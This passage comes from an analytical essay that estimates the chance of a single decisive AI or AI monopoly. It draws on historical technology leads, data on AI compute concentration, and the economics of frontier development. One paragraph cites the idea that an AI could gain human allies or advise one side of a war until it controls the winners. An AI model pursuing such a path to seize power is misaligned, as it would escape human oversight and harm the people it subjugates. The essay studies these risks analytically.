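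In the discussion under Grace's summary of Bostrom, readers disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world. One thought it could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few nuclear bombs and built more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

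In May 1949, while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs, an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to force a surrender. The plan called for more than twice as many bombs as the United States had owned a year earlier. The bombers were slow, and many would have had to cross defended territory to reach their targets. The United States had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it could not have occupied the Soviet Union even after a successful attack.

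The United States therefore seems unlikely to have had a decisive strategic advantage at any time before 1949. Its arsenal became enormous only after the monopoly ended, reaching 1,169 bombs in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the total peaked at 31,255 in 1967, when at least four other countries had the bomb. History might have gone very differently if the country had owned a thousand bombs and the aircraft to deliver them in 1947.

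The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States some protection and influence. Stalin turned down Kim Il Sung's early requests for help in invading South Korea, partly because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, and the Soviet bomb seems to have been one reason. But the monopoly did not stop the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of Berlin that June. It is also hard to tell what the bomb contributed because the United States was so strong in general. The country produced almost half of the world's output just after the war, according to an article from the think tank CIRSD.

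### Shorter and longer leads

In the strategic technology races of the Cold War that Bostrom's book lists, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead. The gaps between the first and second country, in calendar years, were four for the fission bomb, one for the hydrogen bomb, one for the intercontinental missile, one for launching a satellite, none for putting a person in space and five for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, with a median of one. Some gaps depend on what counts as success. Bostrom lists the United States as first with an intercontinental missile, in 1959, but the Soviet Union had flown one in August 1957. The gap for the hydrogen bomb grows from one year to three if a Soviet test counts only when fusion produced most of the energy.

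The United States had a longer lead over the third country to test a fission bomb. Britain tested one seven years after the United States, France fifteen years after and China nineteen. Estimates based only on the gap between the first and second countries will miss cases where a monopoly ends quite soon but only two countries have the technology for a long time.

Britain held on to some of its early industrial technology for longer, though its laws failed to stop the technology from spreading abroad. From 1719 it barred skilled workers from taking certain trades abroad, and it later banned the export of textile machinery. Richard Arkwright opened the first successful water-powered cotton mill in 1771. Samuel Slater learned the business in an English mill, memorized the designs, and sailed to the United States in 1789. The next year he had similar machines running in Rhode Island, so Britain's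 lead over the United States in this technology was about nineteen years. Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the ban on exporting machines in 1843.

In his AI Impacts post, Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that these bans failed, but argues that a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project. That is plausible, since thousands of people knew how to run a cotton mill. But Los Alamos is a better comparison for a secret project, and it leaked too. Britain gained a great deal from being first, becoming the world's leading industrial and naval power. But other great powers remained, and several were soon using British methods.

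Larger technological gaps have sometimes ended in conquest. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the middle of his own army. One reader of Grace's summary cites both conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, and says that two are unlikely to be a fluke.

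Other readers replied that the conquistadors owed much of their success to disease and local allies. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor, and tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities joined the final siege. The Inca Empire had just fought a civil war over the succession, which began after an epidemic probably killed the previous ruler. Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could also find human allies, and might advise one side in a war until it was in charge of the winners. He has a point, but the role of allies makes it difficult to tell how much the technology contributed. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in June 1520, he lost several hundred men in one night despite having steel, guns and horses, and he probably could not have returned without the Tlaxcalans.

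Some of the less famous Spanish campaigns in the Americas failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico. In southern Chile, the Mapuche adopted horses and new tactics, defeated the Spanish repeatedly and kept most of their independence until the nineteenth century. Both cases belong in any reference class of small Spanish forces facing much larger American populations.

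The English East India Company's monopoly came from a royal charter, not a technology, but the case is relevant because the company came to govern territory. It won the battle of Plassey in 1757, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, and had an army of about 200,000 in the early 1800s. The British government took control only gradually. In 1773 the company needed a public loan of £1.4 million, and Parliament used the occasion to begin regulating how it ruled. A government board supervised its political decisions from 1784. The company lost most of its trading monopoly in India in 1813 and its remaining commercial privileges in 1833. The Crown took over completely in 1858, after a large rebellion.

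The East India Company's history partly supports Paul Christiano's view that a state would confiscate the assets of a firm that became too powerful, but the British state took 101 years after the Battle of Plassey to finish doing so. The company also governed people far from London who had no say in British politics. A government would probably react faster to a company that threatened its power at home, provided it noticed the threat in time.

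Stealth aircraft are the best modern example of a long lead. The United States had one in service in 1983, and the first from a rival, China's J-20, followed in 2017. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation is slow, even for a rich country with good spies. A stolen blueprint leaves out much of what engineers learn by solving thousands of small problems together, and an imitator also needs suitable suppliers, laboratories and testing facilities. China obtained a lot of information about American aircraft and still struggled for years to build a suitable engine. Gilli and Gilli contrast this with the British battleship *Dreadnought* of 1906, which Germany matched in about three years using its existing industry. The American lead in stealth was very useful against Iraq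 in 1991, but it did not let the United States give orders to Russia or China, which both had nuclear weapons.

| Case | Lead over the next competitor | How the lead ended | What the holder gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | 4 years | Soviet industry, helped by spies | Some deterrence, no domination |
| Five other races on Bostrom's list | 0–5 years, median 1 | The rival's own programme | Prestige or a brief military edge |
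| British cotton-spinning mills, 1771 | About 19 years over the United States | Skilled emigrants | Industrial leadership |
| Cortés in Mexico, 1519 | Decades or more | Conquest of the other side | An empire, with local allies and disease |
| Pizarro in Peru, 1532 | Decades or more | Conquest of the other side | An empire, after a civil war and disease |
| East India Company, 1757 | None in technology; sole English charter | State takeover in stages, 1773–1858 | Rule over much of India |
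| American stealth aircraft, 1983 | About 34 years over China | Slow imitation | Great superiority in regional wars |

### Turning the cases into a number

The six races on Bostrom's list are fairly comparable, since they all involve strategic technologies that rivals were pursuing at the same time. No leader dominated the world in any of them, but that does not justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction, adds one success and one failure to the record. With *s* successes in *n* cases, it gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or here 1/8, about 0.13. The true rate could also be quite high. If each leader had a 39% chance of achieving domination, all six would still fail about one time in twenty.

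These races were also not independent, because they involved the same two leading states in the same conflict, and for most of that time each could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the six races contain only about as much information as two independent cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/4.

In the worked example, changing the chance of a decisive lead with a monopoly from 0.5 to 1/8 reduces the total chance of a single decisive AI from 0.088 to 0.043. But the estimator should then also reconsider the chance of a decisive lead without a monopoly, because 0.1 is almost as high as 1/8. Keeping the original ratio of five to one lowers that chance to 0.025 and the total to 0.022. Someone who finds the historical reference class convincing therefore has reason to cut the estimate by about three quarters.

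Someone else might choose encounters between societies with very unequal technology, many of which ended in conquest. The two classes differ mainly in the size of the technological gap. Cold War rivals were usually within a few years of each other, whereas the Aztecs had no iron weapons, guns or horses. Kokotajlo's claim about thirty-year leads relies on the same difference. An estimator who expects AI to progress slowly has good reason to use the Cold War races. One who expects a few months' lead to become a gap like the one between Spain and the Aztecs has to give more weight to the conquests, and should also count the failed expeditions. It would be a mistake to choose a class because its answer is more welcome and then present its rate as the historical rate.

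### Does the nuclear case carry over to AI?

Rivals can copy software more easily than a nuclear bomb, which requires scarce material. Soviet spies could send home drawings, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's parameters has the finished product and needs only the chips and skill to run it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that a huge lead in capability is unlikely if developers cannot prevent theft by well-resourced states. Rivals may not need to steal the model. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) argues that distillation of publicly available systems can give them much of what they want. Chips, like uranium, are a physical input that governments can control. But Hatz reports the objections that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that nothing in nuclear history corresponds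 to the release of a trained model's parameters.

On these grounds, a monopoly on AI would probably be shorter than the American nuclear monopoly. It might still give its holder more power while it lasted, because easy copying also helps the leader. The United States needed four years to go from 2 bombs to 170, and that delay was a large part of why its monopoly brought so little. An AI developer could install a new model on every chip it controls within days.

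Gilli and Gilli's work suggests that a follower that steals today's best model does not necessarily gain the skills and equipment to train the next one. The theft would bring the follower level for a while, but the leader might then pull ahead again. To keep up, the follower would have to steal repeatedly or build a strong research organisation of its own. AI is therefore easier to copy at any one moment than a stealth aircraft, but keeping up with the leader over time may be nearly as hard.

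Another difference is that atomic bombs could not do the research needed to build better ones, and America's lead shrank from four years with fission to between one and three with fusion. If AI does the research that produces better AI, a lead could grow instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, even against a country with nuclear weapons. None of the technologies in the table could do research, so their histories can't settle whether he is right.

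It's also unclear whether AI will have a single moment of success like the first atomic test. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the argument for racing depends on superhuman AI shifting the balance of power suddenly, as the bomb did. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the first country to develop it might gain no decisive military advantage. *Against racing to AGI* cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and doubt that countries can quickly turn AI into military dominance. British cotton machinery is a closer match than the bomb for AI that spreads gradually, although it comes up much less often in the debate.

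Comparisons between AI development and the Manhattan Project have become common in Washington, where a congressional commission proposed a similar programme for AI in 2024. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that analysts have given too little attention to how the two technologies differ in who commands them, what safety means and the idea of a Manhattan Project. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The heads of AI companies also make hugely consequential decisions alone, but they decide whether to release a product, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. Gibbons thinks the analogy is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility, but it breaks down because nobody has released a nuclear weapon for the public to use and improve.

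This difference affects how long a monopoly could last. An AI company that sells access to its best model gives rivals something to learn from every day. The closest the United States came to releasing the bomb publicly was the Smyth Report, and anyone who read it still needed a reactor. AI companies also have strong reasons to keep selling. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) argues that finance and the pursuit of profit set today's race apart from the Manhattan Project, and repeats a colleague's remark that ending the wartime project would not have caused a stock market crash. *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) goes further, arguing that it is too late for governments to monopolise AI because the main developers, investments and intellectual property are private. That seems too strong, since a government can take over private firms, and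 private contractors did much of the Manhattan Project's work.

Hatz gives the best general defence of the nuclear comparison. Differences between AI and bombs can be as informative as similarities. For instance, knowing why inspectors could count warheads helps explain why they would struggle to count copies of a model. Past failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings about what rivals will refuse. The period also shows that governments will sometimes consider proposals that would normally seem absurd, such as international ownership of a whole industry. Hatz accepts that one historical case cannot establish a general rule, and this defence does not make the four years from 1945 to 1949 a forecast for AI.

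Ord uses the Manhattan Project to judge how long an AI monopoly might last. The project had wartime censorship, a remote site and severe penalties for spies, but important ideas still reached the Soviet Union between about two months and two years after the breakthrough. He argues that an AI company should expect to keep its secrets less well, because it lacks those protections and operates in a city, with staff who change jobs and customers all over the world. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the same period. He recalls the physicists who wanted to keep fission research from the Nazis, and urges AI laboratories to tighten their security before it is too late.

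Ord acknowledges the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could draw on Communist sympathisers among Western scientists. No government today has a following like that. But today's spies can break into computers from abroad, and a model's parameters fit on a few disks. Ord's argument is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a leader can keep its methods secret for years, but much weaker evidence about whether a lead of a few months would be enough.

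## How concentrated AI development is and whether the market tends towards one company

No company has a monopoly on frontier AI at the end of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build models at or near the frontier, and several other developers are some months behind. The industry can look competitive or close to a monopoly, depending on whether an analyst counts the companies that own AI chips, the companies that use them, the developers of the best models, or the states with authority over any of these.

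### Owners, users, developers and states

The best public figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which derives them from chip makers' accounts, company announcements, analysts' reports and the electrical capacity of data centres. Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. The conversion leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two companies with the same total may not be able to train equally good models.

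Google owned the most AI compute of any company at the end of 2025, about 5 million H100 equivalents or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's estimates for the next four companies: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. By Epoch AI's calculation, these five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5% between them, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

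The ranking of users is quite different, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which cover research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
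| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five developers together at probably under half. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't tell which had more. The percentages depend on how long new chips take to install. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running and OpenAI used 11% of them; if it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI used nearly 15%. The AI chips that the five developers don't use are probably used for things like choosing adverts, generating video and running smaller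 developers' models.

Ownership of compute matters most in a dispute. A cloud company can refuse to renew a developer's contract, and a government that wants to stop a developer can send its order to whoever owns the data centre. While everyone is still on good terms, use of compute matters more for the pace of research. But a monopoly on AI development depends on who can build frontier AI, which isn't the same as who owns or uses compute. Counting the developers above some compute threshold may therefore be more useful than comparing their shares. If staying at the frontier had required 1 million H100 equivalents in December 2025, three developers would have qualified by Epoch's central estimates, and Meta would have fallen just short. If it had required 1.5 million, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have qualified. Both thresholds are invented, but anyone who thinks compute will decide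 the race needs to choose one to count the contenders.

People often overestimate a developer's compute by counting everything its parent company owns. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, and some of the rest runs search and advertising. Google DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI, although Google's total of 5 million H100 equivalents was nearly three times OpenAI's.

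### One index, several answers

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and ten companies with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 3,750, while three equal shares give 3,333. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same result. The US antitrust authorities' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

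The five largest chip owners hold shares of 25%, 17.5%, 12.5%, 11.25% and 5%, and the squares of these shares add up to 1,239. The owners of the remaining 29% add almost nothing if they are all tiny, and about 140 if each is as large as Oracle. The index is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, as it would be with seven or eight equal owners. The table repeats the calculation for other units, using 16 million H100 equivalents as the total in use.

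| Unit | Largest shares | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI chips | Google 25%, Microsoft 17.5% | 1,240–1,380 | 7–8 |
| Users of all AI compute | OpenAI 11%, Google DeepMind 10% | 330–970 | 10–31 |
| The five developers alone | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26% | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| Revenue from generative AI | Anthropic 33%, OpenAI 20% | 1,460–2,310 | 4–7 |
| Owners of AI chips, by country | United States 71–95%, China 5% | 5,070–9,050 | 1–2 |

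The revenue row uses August 2026 figures from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was about $40 billion, in a market of nearly $200 billion. Anthropic's share is somewhat too high because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut.

The range for countries is wide because Epoch doesn't assign about 24% of the world's AI compute to any country. The index is 9,050 if American companies own all of that compute, which would give the United States 95% of the world total, and about 5,070 if they own none of it. The true figure is probably nearer the top of the range, since American companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave own a good part of the unassigned compute. These shares are based on where the owner has its headquarters, so the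 American share may include data centres in Norway or the Gulf, which another government's police could enter.

By the guidelines' threshold, the use of AI compute is not concentrated, chip ownership is moderately concentrated, and the group of leading developers is highly concentrated. Measured by country, the industry is close to a monopoly. These measures suit different concerns. Concentration among developers is more relevant to the risk of one company dominating AI, and concentration by country to the risk of one government doing so.

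The result also depends on which developers are counted. Epoch AI (2026) started with five American developers, partly because its researchers know them best. Applying the index by country to those five alone would give 10,000, but Chinese developers with less compute may still be competitive. Their data centres seem to be much smaller. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

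### Suppliers that developers cannot easily replace

Several companies further up the supply chain would be hard to replace, including ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses to produce nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Nvidia supplies most of the AI chips outside Google's data centres. Each of the three could hurt AI developers, but in different ways and at different speeds.

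ASML sells to a handful of chip manufacturers and has no direct dealings with most AI developers. If it stopped deliveries, factories could keep making chips on the machines they have. The shortage would build up over years and affect every developer that relies on the same factories. ASML could slow the whole industry, or one country's part of it if a government restricted exports, but it would struggle to favor one American developer over the others.

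TSMC could do so more easily because it decides how much capacity each chip designer gets. If it gave Nvidia some of the capacity Google had counted on, developers that use Google's chips would probably notice within a few quarters. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but a chip designer can't move a finished design to a different factory without a lot of new engineering.

Nvidia can act fastest because it chooses who gets scarce chips first. But its power is limited because four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and the largest of them design their own chips. Google's designs make up about 4 million of the 5 million H100 equivalents Google has. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom, which develops these chips with Google, shipped another 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is more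 than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

Memory could matter as much as these three companies, though it gets less attention. It made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities, so a developer that bought up their output in advance could leave rivals short.

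Suppliers usually have little reason to help one developer eliminate the others. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and is worth $40,000 to a developer. If five developers compete for too few chips, the price may rise close to $40,000. If only one developer is left, it can bargain, and splitting the gain evenly would bring the price down to $25,000. The supplier would then earn about $15,000 less per chip. This reasoning is weaker for a supplier that also builds frontier models, as Google does.

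### How many developers the market can support

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. AI seems to fit this description because training a model costs the same however many customers it has, and a second developer has to pay for its own training. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has this cost structure. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra later found fierce competition between developers, but also economies of scale that might concentrate the market in future.

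Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They compare the cost of training GPT-5, perhaps $1 billion, with OpenAI's 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. The Chinese developer DeepSeek spent just over $5 million training V3, which was better than GPT-4, a model that had cost over $100 million. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway industry in which the first company to build a line would not keep its advantage for long, because the price of laying track halves every eight months.

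But their comparison leaves out most of the cost of staying at the frontier. OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, and roughly half of its compute went to research and training. That is about $8 billion, or 60% of its revenue, and much of it probably went to experiments rather than training finished models. A newcomer trying to match OpenAI would have had to pay for experiments too.

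A follower six months behind can force the leader to keep prices down, and many customers may be happy with the follower's models, but it still cannot build frontier AI. If only the leader could, it would have a monopoly on frontier AI development even in a market full of cheap alternatives.

Goldstein and Salib make a stronger argument when they point to the cost of serving customers. OpenAI uses half of its compute to answer users' requests, and that half has to grow with the number of requests, so a developer with twice the sales saves little per request. That makes AI less of a natural monopoly than ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

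The number of frontier developers that could cover their own costs is roughly the market's revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, divided by what one developer must spend to stay at the frontier. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half goes to research and training again, staying at the frontier costs $25 billion a year. If half of the market's $200 billion in revenue is left after serving customers, the market can support $100 billion ÷ $25 billion = 4 frontier developers.

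The number of developers that can cover their costs will depend on whether revenue or the entry price grows faster. If both triple every year, the number stays at four. If the entry price quadruples each year while revenue triples, it falls to 3 after one year, 2.25 after two and 1.7 after three, when only one developer could cover its costs. If revenue only doubles each year while the entry price triples, the number drops below two after two years.

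So far revenue has kept up. According to You and Bye, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. There is no sign in these figures that the market is running out of room for a second or third developer, but they could change quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

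Developers also partly set the price of entry. The economist John Sutton showed in 1991 that where companies can attract customers by spending more on quality, their spending tends to rise with the size of the market. A bigger market then leads to larger companies rather than more of them. Sutton's theory fits frontier AI well. It predicts that the number of developers will stay small however much the world spends on AI, but not that it will fall to one.

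### Revenue that buys compute

Earlier writers expected user data to drive concentration. A popular model would collect more data, which would make it better and attract more users, as happened with search engines. Goldstein and Salib think user data has become less important since late 2024, because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks whose answers software can mark as right or wrong. Engineers build these tasks, so a developer can have good ones without having many users.

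Revenue can drive a similar loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more compute, which makes the AI better still (You and Bye). Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. Starting from 20%, it would reach about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

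The loop may not run that long, because once the two companies use most of the world's chips, they can't grow faster than chip production. Epoch AI points out that keeping up fourfold growth from that point would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. That would be possible only if AI sped up the whole economy. The loop would also produce two large companies rather than one. If each had 40% of the world's compute, the index would be at least 3,200, which is highly concentrated but far below the 10,000 of a monopoly.

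The loop would produce a single company only if one of the two pulled away from the other, and so far the lead has changed hands instead. Anthropic's share of the pair's combined revenue rose from about 15% at the start of 2025 to about 62% by August 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and OpenAI $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. OpenAI lost the lead despite having the best-known product in the industry, hundreds of millions of users and more compute. The same figures could still concern someone worried about monopoly, since they show that a company can go from a small share to a large one in under two years.

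### Why rivals stay in business

Customers can change models fairly easily. Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a business can move some of its work from one to the other without changing cloud providers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, observes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Switching could become harder as AI agents build up memory of a company's files and habits, but this has not yet stopped large customers from moving.

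Competition has lowered prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) for o3, but $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model it released in August 2025. In 2026 it cut the prices of two newer models after business customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they seem to affect the market more by forcing competitors to lower prices than through their own sales.

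Large companies also help their competitors' competitors stay in business. Fortune (2026) reports that outside estimates put Amazon's stake in Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens in per cent. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon also invested in OpenAI in February 2026, alongside Nvidia. Even SpaceX, which has its own frontier developer, has rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

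Google supports Anthropic even though Google DeepMind competes with it directly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. Another $15.2 billion of loans pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company that rents them for Anthropic stops paying. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced these plans. A rival with a good product can therefore raise money on a scale that might once have seemed possible only for the largest companies.

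Critics think such deals weaken competition. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that exchanging cloud services for shares ties the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* similarly argues that developers depend on the cloud companies, which can afford years of losses. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes the industry as three coalitions (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with DeepMind) in which the developers are subordinate partners.

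The coalitions have since become much looser. OpenAI now rents computing power from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic rents it from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX. A developer with four or five suppliers is harder to control than one with a single supplier. The critics are still right that a few owners of chips could act together, or that a government could make them, and a developer with almost no chips of its own would have little defence.

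### What a crash would do

A fall in the market could remove some of these competitors. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash like those of the railways, unless regulators act first.

American railways are a good precedent for consolidation. Many went bankrupt after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track. Kshirsagar finds the same pattern in electricity after 1932 and telecommunications after 2000. In those industries, newcomers and customers could at least use track and cable that lasted for decades. AI chips may be out of date in one to three years, so a newcomer that bought a bankrupt data centre would get equipment too old to compete at the frontier. Kshirsagar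 expects only companies with large and steady cash flows to survive, and names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

The independent developers are financially exposed because they must meet fixed costs from a variable income. Anthropic has promised to buy about $800 billion of compute, according to Mowshowitz. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be $80 billion a year, more than the company was earning in August 2026. With no income, its $131 billion in cash would cover about twenty months of these payments. OpenAI looks weaker in the short run, with an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

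The guarantees that help Anthropic grow could speed up consolidation if the company failed. Broadcom could take over the lease on the chips or have them sold. Google, a guarantor that also competes with Anthropic, can take over the lease at one of the five data centres if the tenant stops paying, so a crash could leave Google with its rival's data centre.

Even a severe crash would probably leave more than one developer. If Google absorbed Anthropic, the index for the five leading developers would rise from about 2,220 to 3,220, because a merger adds twice the product of the two shares, or 2 × 19.4 × 25.8. Four developers would remain, three of them inside or linked to companies with other sources of income. Those companies may be weaker than they look. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five largest chip owners would exceed the cash their businesses generate in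 the third quarter, so they too depend on lenders. A crash would also reduce the leader's research spending, so other developers could spend less and still stay at the frontier.

### The fear that created OpenAI

People can respond to the prospect of a monopoly by building a competitor, which is how OpenAI, one of today's leading developers, began. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and seemed to have a large lead in researchers, data and computing power. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did so first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation. The emails became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI.

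OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit, with pledges of $1 billion. Its founders soon worried about one another as well as Google. In September 2017, during talks about creating a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Elon Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over human-level AI. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent such a dictatorship, which he feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create. Musk left the board in early 2018. That December he wrote that OpenAI had no chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change.

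He was wrong about that. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the models that led to ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with the company's direction, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the five developers in Epoch's table, therefore exist at least partly because their founders distrusted the leading company at the time.

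OpenAI's story is good evidence that a feared monopoly can attract rivals, but it is only one case, and people remember it because the rival succeeded. Entry has also become much more expensive. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, so the $1 billion pledged in 2015 would now pay for less than 3% of one. A new group of worried donors probably could not repeat what OpenAI did, but Google, Meta or a government could, as could a breakaway group of well-known researchers if investors backed them.

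### One company or one country

The worked estimate's 0.3 chance of a monopoly at the critical time covers monopolies held by a company or by a government. Also for illustration, this can be split into a 0.1 chance for a company and 0.2 for a government. The evidence on revenue, prices and investment is mostly about company monopolies, and it points to a few developers rather than one. Someone persuaded by it might halve the chance of a company monopoly to 0.05, which would lower the chance of any monopoly to 0.25 and the chance of a single decisive AI from 0.088 to 0.08.

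The change is small because competition between American companies does nothing to stop the US government from taking control of them all. American companies own at least 71% of the world's AI compute, and the five developers that use the most compute are all American. The larger part of the estimate depends more on what the US government decides to do than on how the market develops.

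## How far ahead the leading developer is and how rivals catch up

In the first half of 2026, the leading American developers released models of similar strength within about two months of one another. Chinese developers trailed them by six weeks to eight months, depending on the test. Rivals catch up partly because a leader's products reveal a good deal about how it built them. A leader could try to hide its discoveries instead, but Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how far ahead that would put it.

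### From scores to months

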